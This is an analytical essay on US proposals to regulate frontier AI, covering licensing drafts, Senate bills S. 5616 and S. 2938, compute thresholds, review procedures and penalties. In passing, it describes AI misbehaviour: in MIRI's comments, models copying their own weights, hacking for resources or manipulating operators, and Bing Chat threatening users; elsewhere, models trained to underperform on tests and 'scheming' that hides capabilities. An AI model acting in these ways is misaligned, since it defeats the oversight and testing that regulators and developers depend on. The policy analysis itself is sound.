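The draft did not say what score an application needed. The agency would have written the scoring rules and updated them at least once a year, and it could have counted an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz strongly objected that a developer could invest in an expensive project without knowing what would be enough for approval, and that officials could refuse companies they disliked or favour established ones over newcomers. He mentioned Elon Musk as someone the government might refuse.

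Robins wanted more fixed requirements, but he recognised that companies will look for ways round any fixed list, and that a list strict enough to stop a determined evader has to be stricter for everyone. The drafters chose to rely on officials' judgement instead. This requires the agency to be competent and fair for many years, which Robins identified as one of the design's main weaknesses.

Mowshowitz thought the draft's appeals process, which let companies appeal refusals twice, guarded against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst outcome is convicting an innocent person, but with a dangerous model the worst outcome is approving it by mistake. For companies, though, appeals are also the main protection against arbitrary scoring.

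Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejected the whole draft as an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it occurs, and American courts almost always strike such bans down. The objection therefore depends on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. It is stronger against permits for publishing weights, which resembles publishing other code, than against permits for a data centre. Mowshowitz replied that people at Cato call everything of this kind unconstitutional, which doesn't answer the legal question.

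In case a court agreed with Duffield, the draft included a provision for judges to rewrite any unconstitutional part so that it still reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, mocked this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought it was sensible drafting, although he admitted that American courts normally lack the power to rewrite a law this way.

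Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the draft the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read. He pointed to the agency's rulemaking powers, and Mowshowitz agreed with him on one of them. Ordinarily, when Congress rejects an agency's rule, the agency cannot reissue it in substantially the same form. Under the draft, changing one threshold by 20 per cent would have made it a different rule, so if Congress had rejected a threshold of 10^24, the agency could have issued one of 8 × 10^23. Mowshowitz wanted this provision removed.

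Mowshowitz was also sceptical about the section on open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The agency was supposed to weigh each model's risks and benefits and make no automatic decisions. But a developer can't monitor or shut down a model that other people run on their own computers, and those people can train away its safeguards. Mowshowitz, who thinks dangerous open models should be illegal, concluded that a high-concern open model could never honestly pass. If he is right, the draft implicitly banned publishing the weights of such models.

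The agency would also have had to define the highest tier. It would have had to consider whether a system's design was fundamentally safe, whether there was a mathematical proof that it was robustly aligned, and whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself without help, or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz did not think any system powerful enough to belong in this tier could meet those tests with known methods. In practice, the tier would have banned the most capable systems, like Gladstone's Tier 4, but without a numerical threshold. A developer could not have known how close it was to the ban until the agency had written the definition.

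The draft would also have made developers strictly liable for harm, even harm they could not have foreseen. It would have let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, with powers to suspend permits, seize model weights and stop all frontier development. Mowshowitz saw no good alternative to emergency powers if a system ever needed to be stopped at once, but he thought the liability provisions probably went too far.

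He judged the draft favourably overall. He also asked a friend with political experience to read it, and the friend called it "a very good v1". The friend's main complaint was that a new agency is slow to set up and an existing one could have taken on the work sooner.

### The 2025 redraft

The Center for AI Policy published a second version, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, on 30 April 2025. The outline on the group's *Model Legislation* page (2025) again includes permits, hardware monitoring, liability reform, emergency powers and a dedicated government office. The main difference in the outline is that permits are now "based on independent private audits". It does not mention levels of concern.

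In the 2024 draft, government officials scored the application, and outside audits were only one of the conditions a panel might impose. Basing permits on audits would move much of the technical work to private firms. The agency would then need fewer specialists of its own, which might ease the worry that it would be unable to review applications within 60 days. It could also leave officials less room to reward companies they like. But auditors can be biased too, especially if developers choose and pay them, so the government would still need to check their work.

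### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, also proposed licensing by an independent agency. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes expanding the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Department of Commerce, into this agency. Commissioners from both parties would run it, and fees from the companies it regulated could fund it.

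The group describes its system as "three-tiered", but the three licences cover different activities and are not steps of increasing compute:

- A developer needs a training licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and must submit plans for managing the risks and shutting the model down.
- A cloud provider or data centre needs a compute licence if it operates above 10^17 operations per second. It must track its hardware and identify its customers.
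- A company that builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, for which it declares the purpose and the industry.

The training threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. The hardware threshold is a thousandth of the order's figure for clusters, equal to roughly 100 of the chips Meta used. A data centre at that threshold would need more than three years at full theoretical speed to train a model up to the 10^25 threshold. The compute licence makes more sense as a way to keep track of chips, since a developer could otherwise avoid attention by renting from many small providers at once. The imaginary model trained with 2.1 × 10^24 operations would not need a training licence from ControlAI's regulator, but the owner of its 500-chip cluster would need a compute licence.

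The application licence is meant to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and then getting approval for just one harmless use. It would also apply to far more companies than the training licence, because many businesses can build on the same model. ControlAI wanted automatic approval for applications that closely resemble existing ones and add no significant capability.

Some prohibitions would apply at any level of compute. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks or AI that escapes its designated environment, and AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". These prohibitions address the objection that a compute threshold misses dangerous small models, but the proposal has no test for when a model surpasses human intelligence. The rule on AI improving AI also seems too broad, because read literally, it would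 stop an engineer from using a language model to fix a bug in training software.

### Dean Ball's transparency statute

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which has no compute threshold and would not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. The draft states that liability law is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to AI.

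Any developer that, together with its affiliates, spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety and security framework. A developer would have to publish a specification of how its model should behave if it averaged at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and minors might foreseeably use the product, or if it had a language model made mainly for children. The user threshold is more than 800 times the 30,000 in the Beyer–Eshoo bill.

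An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, gives an argument for applying thresholds to companies instead of individual models. Developers increasingly combine several models with other software, so the risk can come from the combination. A company threshold covers everything the company builds, including combinations that a threshold for each model can miss. The essay also criticizes rules that target particular uses of AI, because compliance costs for users also discourage development.

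The safety framework would describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through certain routes, including cyberattacks, the creation of biological and other weapons, and a model evading human control. The company would have to state which test results would make it stop training or deployment, and explain any "multi-tiered thresholds" it used. Ball's draft thus still allowed graduated tiers, but the company would choose them and base them on capabilities. The company could also leave harmless models out of the framework if it explained why.

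The FTC would enforce these duties. The draft requires the company to publish a framework but does not separately require the company to follow it. The FTC might still treat a failure to follow the framework as deceptive, but a company that set weak limits and kept to them would face a much lower risk of enforcement.

In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for three years in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure, including disclosure of safety assessments. This ban applied only to the extent that the duties regulated how developers build, test and release models. States could still regulate the people and companies that use AI, and their general consumer protection and criminal laws would still apply.

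A spending threshold avoids arguments about how to count operations, but the company has to decide which salaries, data purchases and contracts are "predominantly attributable" to frontier research. A spending threshold also takes effect more slowly than a compute threshold. A developer that newly crosses $1 billion has 120 days to publish its framework, counted from when the spending appears in its audited accounts. If it crosses in February and its auditors finish that year's accounts the following March, the framework is not due until July, about 17 months after it crossed the threshold.

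## The Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework and bill, 2024

On 16 April 2024, a week after the Center for AI Policy announced its draft law, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) published a two-page framework that combined the 10^26 threshold with a licence. They sent it to the Senate's AI working group, which was preparing a general plan for AI policy under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. In December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan (D-New Hampshire) introduced a bill based on the framework, but it replaced the licence with a review that the government could choose not to carry out.

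The senators gave their reasons in a covering letter, reproduced in full in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024). Officials and researchers had warned that advanced AI could help terrorists or hostile states develop weapons. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, for instance, had told a Senate committee that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could create a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators accepted that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried that a model could gather it in one place and explain it to people with no training.

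The letter described the reporting duties in Biden's executive order and asked Congress to consider a permanent framework, which a later president could not simply revoke. The senators called it "an attempt to start a dialogue" and wanted it to supplement proposals on other AI risks, such as fraud and bias.

### One threshold, several licences

A model had to meet two conditions to be covered. It had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it had to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. (The copy in AGORA carries the label "enacted", but the framework was only ever a proposal.)

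Because a model had to meet both conditions, the capability condition could only reduce the number of models covered. It would probably have exempted very few, since most developers who use that much compute are building general-purpose systems. A huge model that only forecast the weather might have been exempt. The condition could not have brought in small, specialised models like MegaSyn, which used too little compute to be covered whatever their purpose.

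Developers would have had duties at three points. Before starting a training run, they would have notified the oversight body. During development, they would have built in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and protected the model against leaks and theft. Before release, they would have needed an evaluation and a licence. The evaluation could have considered only whether the safeguards against those four threats were sufficient, so a regulator could not have refused a licence because a model was biased or likely to put people out of work.

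The framework proposed a "tiered licensing structure" with tiers based on assessed risk rather than compute. A low-risk model could get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might get one only for limited public use or for vetted customers. A model trained with 10^27 operations could therefore have received a broader licence than one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, if the regulator thought it was safer.

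The senators left most licensing details for later. They did not say how many tiers there would be, how a regulator would measure risk, who would run the evaluation or how long a decision could take. They also did not mention penalties or appeals.

They also left open who the regulator would be, and offered four options:

- a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly examine foreign investments for security risks;
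- the Department of Commerce, using NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security;
- the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and has experience with supercomputers and classified information;
- a new agency.

Commerce had a head start with AI companies because its Bureau was already collecting reports under Biden's order. Energy had no similar head start, but it knew far more about nuclear weapons. Whichever option Congress chose, the senators wanted the staff to include AI scientists and engineers as well as specialists in the four threats, with some staff on loan from other agencies. They also wanted the regulator to study unforeseen risks and report on them to Congress.

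### Misuse and loss of control

The senators asked for comments by 17 May, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. One reply came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI smarter than people. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) welcomed the framework but argued that it dealt only with misuse and left out the danger that a model might act harmfully even when its users meant well.

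MIRI used the term "model autonomy" for risks such as a model launching a cyberattack to get more resources, copying its own weights to a less secure computer or manipulating the people operating it. Microsoft's Bing Chat set a mild precedent in 2023 when it threatened users, which nobody at Microsoft had intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to test their models for these risks. Biden's order had also listed evading human control as an example of a dangerous capability. The senators kept the order's compute threshold and its concern with weapons and hacking, but dropped that example.

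Adding loss of control to the framework's list of risks would also have changed its timing. A terrorist can't misuse a model that only its developer has, unless he steals it, but an autonomous model could do harm during training or internal testing, before anyone applied for a licence to release it. MIRI therefore wanted evaluations to begin during training.

MIRI admitted that these evaluations would be hard. Experts can test for misuse by choosing a dangerous task and seeing whether a novice completes it with the model's help. Testing for autonomy would require knowing everything the model can do, and no science exists for telling when testers have found all of it. MIRI thought this was a reason to do the research soon. It is also a practical problem for a licensing law, because a regulator needs some basis for granting a licence. Still, the senators could have required developers to run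 the available tests and report the results without making a licence depend on them.

MIRI also expected the compute threshold to need lowering, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that required 10^26 operations in April 2024 would require only 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, about a third of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. MIRI wanted the regulator to have the power to change the threshold quickly and hoped that capability thresholds would eventually replace it.

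MIRI also argued that a regulator should treat a model with public weights as if its developer had never fine-tuned it for safety, because users can cheaply train away the safeguards. This was a problem for the licence for open release, because the framework's evaluation considered only whether the developer had built in "sufficient safeguards". The senators did not distinguish between open and closed models, although for an open model the regulator would have had to ask what the model could do once users had removed those safeguards.

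MIRI wanted the framework to require outside audits, because AI companies "should not be responsible for grading their own homework". The senators' bill instead made developers responsible for testing their own models.

### The working group's roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) appeared on 15 May, two days before comments on the framework were due. Democrats Schumer of New York and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico wrote it with Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The same four senators had received the letter a month earlier. The 31-page roadmap did not mention the framework, proposed no licence or new regulator, and gave no compute figure.

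The bipartisan Senate AI roadmap was mainly a list of topics for Senate committees to work on. Its largest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defence. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024), in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, pointed out that it did not "even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law like the one Europe had adopted.

The working group noted that some experts had suggested regulating models by the amount of computation or the number of parameters, while others preferred to classify AI by its use. The group favoured a system based on capabilities, and encouraged committees to explore "proxy metrics" where tests could not yet measure capabilities directly. Training compute is the obvious candidate for such a metric, so a 10^26 threshold could have fitted the roadmap as a temporary measure.

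The roadmap also turned several of the framework's proposals into questions for committees. The framework would have required an evaluation before every covered release, but the working group asked committees to work out when such a requirement would be justified. It also asked them to investigate how open and restricted release differ, where the framework had proposed a separate licence for each. In the meantime, the working group encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed industry standards.

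The working group went further than the framework in a few places. It asked committees to define artificial general intelligence and assess how likely and how dangerous it would be. It also wanted rules for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Department of Energy does with certain nuclear information. Classification could be a heavier restriction than any licence in the framework, because a company would struggle to sell a classified model to the public.

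The rest is understandably cautious, because the working group was looking for points of agreement. It had held nine forums with more than 150 experts. The forum on long-term risks included Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Participants disagreed widely about how likely a catastrophe was, but agreed that the field needed more research and standard baselines for assessing risk.

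Frazier (2024) reported in *The Road to Regulating AI* that critics objected to the roadmap's emphasis on innovation and lack of detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) warned that leaving the details to committees could delay a law until it was too late. It also noted that senators had set up the working group because AI did not fit within any one committee.

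The Future of Life Institute still wanted licences, with several thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the law. Its examples were 10^25 operations, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion training tokens or a certain score on a benchmark. This would make the law harder to evade, since a developer who used less compute might still exceed one of the other limits. But it would also cover many more ordinary models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama described earlier, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have far exceeded the training data limit.

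### Which models and developers S. 5616 covered

The senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December, about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended. The bill kept the framework's threshold of "greater than" 10^26 operations and its capability condition, with slightly different wording. A model also had to be either general-purpose or "designed to produce outputs" relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years.

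The bill added radiological threats, naming them separately from nuclear ones. The framework had listed nuclear threats but not radiological ones, although the April letter had described a study in which a language model gave instructions for a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material.

The bill's threshold applied to the "total quantity" of compute used to train a model. In the earlier example, a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning. Biden's order left it unclear whether these counted as one training run, but the bill's wording is most naturally read as adding them together, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold.

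The senators also added a condition that the model "is accessible to users in the United States". This would have brought in foreign developers who offered their models to Americans. Read literally, however, the definition would not cover a model until its release, which is too late for a review before release. A court would probably have rejected that reading, since the bill repeatedly refers to people "seeking to deploy" a covered model and its definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a training run. The drafters could have fixed this by writing "is or will be accessible".

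The bill would not have required a review of a model that stayed inside the company, because it defined deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", whether by selling it or by publishing the weights. A developer could have used a covered model for its own research indefinitely without notifying anyone. MIRI had asked for evaluations partly because of the risks of internal use.

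The definition of a developer included anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. If a company published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a start-up spent a few thousand dollars adapting it for tax advice, the start-up would apparently also be a covered developer and would have to run the government's evaluation before releasing its version. Covering fine-tuning has a safety rationale, because it can remove safeguards, but the bill contained no lighter procedure for small changes. This would have been a heavy burden for a small company, even though the senators had written into the bill that new requirements should not keep new entrants out.

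### The take-home test

The senators chose Commerce from their four candidate regulators, but added some features of an interagency body. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the department, led by a Senate-confirmed official with national security experience. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office would have had staff with expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

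The office would have had a year from the bill's enactment to design the evaluation. The sponsors called it a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan). The description is fair because the government would have written the questions, and the developer would have run the test on its own model and sent back the results.

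The test had to show whether the model's outputs increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks compared with a "baseline risk". The bill defined the baseline as a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to a covered frontier model. A model that repeats a fact anyone can find in a library therefore adds little to the risk. This definition addresses the point the senators had conceded in April, that dangerous information was often already online.

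Suppose the office gives a group of novices a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles a step in making a weapon. Ten per cent succeed without a covered model and 30 per cent succeed with the developer's new model, an increase of 20 percentage points over the baseline. The office then has to decide whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The bill required standard rubrics for that decision but let the office set the passing mark.

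The result would have depended heavily on the office's choice of baseline, because the bill referred only to "a person", and novices and trained biologists have very different abilities. The novices could also have used any model below the compute threshold, so the baseline would have risen as smaller models improved. A new frontier model might then have passed more easily even if it was as dangerous in absolute terms as earlier ones. However, the baseline excluded every covered model, so a developer could not have defended its model by showing that a competitor's covered model was already as dangerous.

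The greater weakness was that the office would have relied mostly on the developer's own test results. It could have requested any additional materials it needed, but the bill did not expressly entitle it to test the model itself. If a developer ran a test carelessly, or trained the model to do badly on it, the office would have had to detect this from the documents it received. The bill let NIST's AI Safety Institute offer developers best practices and technical help, but did not assign it to check their results.

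The bill did little about loss of control, because the office could have required tests only for the five listed risks. A model that hacked other computers on its own initiative might have counted as a cyber risk, but a tendency to deceive its operators would have counted only if it contributed to one of the five. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore overstated the bill's scope by saying that it guarded against both misuse and "misalignment", in which models behave in ways their developers did not intend. The office could have examined other dangers in its studies of unforeseen risks, the first of which was due within three years.

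### Notice, review and prohibition

A developer that wanted to release a covered model would have run the test, then notified the office in writing and submitted the results. The office could have reviewed the model or taken no action.

If the office chose to review the model, it would have graded the test results with its rubrics, decided whether the developer had sufficiently reduced the five risks, and checked that the developer was following the bill's other requirements. It would have had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. The bill did not say when the office must accept a notice or on what grounds it could refuse one, so a slow office could have delayed the start of the 90 days. The deadline for a second review was much clearer, because the 90 days ran from the date the office received the request.

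The office could have prohibited deployment only if it found that the model posed insufficiently mitigated risks to national security. It would have had to explain its decision and notify the developer within five days of completing the review. The office could have fined a developer for failing to meet the cybersecurity standards, but could not have prohibited deployment on that ground alone.

A developer whose model was prohibited could submit new material and ask for another review, which the office had to prioritise and complete within 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. The bill did not provide for an appeal to the courts, although the general law on challenging federal agencies would presumably have applied.

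If the developer used both remedies in turn, the original review and notice could take 95 days, the second review and notice another 95, and the appeal 90. The total could reach 280 days, or about nine months, even if the developer replied immediately each time. That delay might cost a company selling access to a frontier model more than repairing the safeguards, so most developers would probably have started with the repairs.

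### Penalties and funding

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. The office could have fined a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to comply with any other part of the bill. Only the prison sentence required knowledge, although the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) described both as penalties for known violations. The fines also applied to the bill's requirements that owners of the largest data centres report those facilities and that sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing identify foreign customers.

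A developer that broke the law for 70 days could have owed about $70 million in fines, as much as Heim and Koessler's low estimate of the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations.

However, the bill gave a dishonest developer a reason not to notify the office. The office could review a model only after receiving a notice and prohibit it only after a review, and the prison sentence applied only to prohibited models. A developer that released a dangerous model without notice therefore risked fines and a court order but not prison, while one that gave notice and then released the model despite a prohibition risked both fines and prison. The Center for AI Policy's own draft had a similar flaw, with a lighter sentence for never applying for a permit than for ignoring a refusal.

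The bill authorised $50 million for the office but did not specify how many years this would cover. Congress would still have had to provide the money through a separate spending law. The bill would also have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for staff.

A few dozen specialists might have been enough for the reviews themselves. If each of the 15 companies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's highest estimate released two covered models a year, the office would have received 30 notices a year. The number would have been higher if every fine-tuned version needed a separate notice.

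### From a licence to a review

The bill kept the framework's threshold and all four of its risks, but it changed what had to happen before a release:

| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notice to the regulator | No notice |
| During development | Safeguards and cybersecurity | Standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity, with reports |
| Evaluation | Required, but no evaluator named | Developer runs the government's test |
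| Before release | Licence | Test results and notice, with an optional review |
| Possible outcomes | Open release, limited public use or vetted customers only | Release or prohibition |
| Regulator | Four options | New office in Commerce |

Most importantly, the bill changed what happened when the government did nothing. Under the framework, a developer could not release a model without a licence, so an overworked regulator would have held up safe models along with dangerous ones. The bill let a developer go ahead unless the office acted, so an overworked office would have let some models through without examining them. This was much easier on developers, and it reduced the risk that officials would favour established companies by approving them faster.

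Because the bill dropped the notice before training, the government might have learned of a covered model only when it was finished. Developers would have had to report on their security and red-teaming, but the bill set no deadlines for those reports, though Commerce could have. When the senators introduced the bill, Biden's order still required developers to report their training plans, so dropping the notice may have seemed harmless. President Trump revoked the order a month later.

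The bill was stricter than the framework in one respect. The framework's licensing tiers would have let a developer offer a risky model to vetted customers, such as a laboratory working on vaccines. The bill dropped these tiers, so the office could only allow or prohibit a model's deployment, which meant any access for anyone outside the company. A developer might have proposed a limited release when asking for a second review, but the bill gave the office no express power to approve one release and forbid another.

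The Center for AI Policy supported the bill, although earlier that year it had proposed a separate permit for each stage of development. It argued that the bill would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". The claim about innovation is easier to accept than the one about security, because the security depended largely on the office choosing to review a model and on the developer having tested it honestly.

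### "Presumption of approval"

In their summary, the sponsors promised "a presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment". The Center for AI Policy and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated the phrase, but it does not appear in S. 5616.

The phrase is loosely accurate. Under section 5, a developer did not need the office's approval and could release the model if nobody at Commerce acted. The office did not have to review the model, and it had discretion ("may") over whether to prohibit deployment even after finding a serious risk.

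Section 5 did not contain a presumption in the stricter sense of a rule for how officials should decide when the evidence is unclear. Once a review began, the office had to determine whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risks, and it had no instruction to presume so. The bill would have allowed officials who found the test results ambiguous either to clear the model or to prohibit it.

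The bill also did not provide for automatic approval if the office missed the 90-day review deadline, and it set no other consequence for lateness. If the office had completed its review on day 120 and prohibited the model on day 122, it would have missed that deadline but still met the requirement to give notice of a prohibition within five days of completing the review. The developer could have argued that the late review was invalid, but it would have had to persuade the Secretary or a court.

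The bill was also unclear on whether a developer could release its model during the 90 days. FedScoop reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, and the sponsors' summary used the same term. But section 8 required the developer only to run the evaluation, notify the office and submit the findings, not to wait for an answer. Section 9 forbade the deployment of a model "that has been prohibited", and the office would not yet have prohibited a model still under review. Read literally, the bill allowed a developer to release its model before the 90 days were over.

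The best argument against this reading is that it makes the review nearly pointless. The bill called it a "pre-deployment review" and gave the office the power to prohibit deployment. Both make most sense if deployment has not yet happened. A judge might have concluded that developers had to wait. But judges are usually reluctant to punish people for breaking a rule Congress did not write down, and this bill carried heavy fines.

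Commerce could perhaps have solved the problem by regulation, because Section 8 let the Secretary set timelines for the developer's duties. A rule could have required notice at least 90 days before release, but it still would not have required the developer to keep waiting if the office accepted the notice late or missed its own deadline.

The consequences would have depended on how the developer released the model. If it had kept the weights and sold access over the internet, the office could have prohibited the model on day 80, and the developer would have had to switch it off. Many companies would have waited voluntarily to avoid having to withdraw a product from paying customers. If the developer had published the weights on the first day, the prohibition would have come too late, because people would already have had copies. The developer would probably have committed no crime, because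 it released the model before the prohibition.

The sponsors had compared their review to CFIUS, but the comparison fails on this point. A president can force a foreign buyer to sell an American company after a purchase has closed, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. One sentence forbidding release until the review ended or the 90 days expired would have fixed this. Another sentence approving the model automatically on day 91 would have largely created the presumption the sponsors described.

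## The Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill, 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers of the largest models to give the Department of Energy whatever it needed to test them, but developers would still decide whether to release them. It would not require a licence, unlike the regime they proposed in 2023. The department would use the test results to advise Congress on permanent rules, which might include licensing.

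### Compute and nothing else

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. S. 5616 used the same threshold, but it also required a model to be general-purpose or designed for a sensitive field such as biology. Hawley and Blumenthal left that condition out, so a program that only forecasts the weather would qualify if its training run were large enough. The simpler definition seems a good trade-off for a testing duty, because it avoids arguments over what "general-purpose" means and a harmless model faces only a test.

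The bill is less precise about which operations count. The threshold applies to the computing power with which a system "was trained", but the bill defines computing power as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. Suppose a developer uses 9.8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 5 × 10^24 to check its performance during training. The total is 1.03 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold only if the checking counts. The word "trained" probably excludes the checking, and almost certainly excludes the operations the model later performs for customers.

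The duties in S. 2938 fall on anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. S. 5616 apparently reached every start-up that fine-tuned a covered model, but under S. 2938 a start-up that adapts an open model for tax advice could argue that its changes were not substantial, although the bill doesn't define "substantially".

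The definition of a developer also includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the duties could begin before the model exists. S. 5616 would not have required a review of a model that stayed inside the company. Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy could ask to see such a model, unless the company persuaded a court that it was not "for use" in commerce. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of a covered system, but Congress would have to approve it.

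### The Energy Department's tests

The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The four senators had listed Energy as a possible regulator in 2024 before choosing Commerce. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the choice of an energy agency is practical but will invite scrutiny from civil liberties groups and companies.

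Under the bill, developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, provide any material it needed. This could include the system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs the system, and detailed information about its design and training.

With the weights, the department could run a model on its own computers, which is the bill's clearest advantage over the take-home test in S. 5616. Officials could also fine-tune a copy to remove its safeguards and see what it could then do, which matters most for open models. Because the tests would be classified, a developer would find it harder to train a model to do badly on them.

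The red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Their methods would have to be at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that the department expected people to use in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. Each developer would then receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers had identified. The department would develop plans for containing and reducing the risks, but only as recommendations.

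All this would be expensive, and Coyle (2025), in *Review*, points out that the bill provides no new funding. S. 5616, by contrast, had authorised $50 million. The Energy Department would have to take staff and money from its existing work, at least until Congress gave it more.

The bill also sets no rules for how the department should protect what it receives. Coyle worries that officials could share the material on their own initiative or release it under the Freedom of Information Act. The risk of release under the Act is smaller than he suggests, because the Act exempts trade secrets and classified information. Theft is a more serious problem, because a department that held the weights of every frontier model would be an obvious target for foreign spies, who could run the stolen models without repeating any of the training.

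### No pass mark

Section 4 forbids anyone to deploy a covered system unless they take part in the programme and supply the required material. It does not require the system to pass a test.

A developer that gives the department its model's weights and meets the bill's other requirements may release the model, even if the department reports that its red team found the model could guide a novice through an attack on a city's water supply. A developer that refuses to hand over its training data, perhaps because of a copyright lawsuit, may not release its model, even if the model is harmless.

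This is strange for a safety law, but it fits the bill's stated purpose of giving Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights". Several accounts missed this result. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill contains no such criteria. Biometric Update referred to "pre-market approvals". The sponsors' announcement, published by Senator Hawley's office as *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), more accurately states that developers must submit product information before deployment.

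A bad report might still make a company hesitate, because its directors would have a written government warning that anyone the model later injured would want to use in court. However, classifying the reports might keep them from those plaintiffs, and would also stop customers from using them to compare models.

The bill does not define "participate". A developer might be participating as soon as it has enrolled and answered the department's requests, or only once testing is complete. Under the second reading, a slow department could hold up a model indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no appeal procedure. S. 5616, by contrast, gave its office a 90-day deadline. The first reading fits the text better, because the programme is meant to "offer" testing, but a cautious company would probably wait for its report.

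### What counts as an incident

The tests would measure how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists these kinds:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government will use the system as a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
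- scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do;
- an attempt at any of these.

S. 5616 was limited to biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. S. 2938 names none of these, although its references to weaponisation and threats to infrastructure cover many of the same cases. One gap is that the weaponisation clause applies only to adversaries of the US government, and an American who wants to poison his neighbours is not obviously one.

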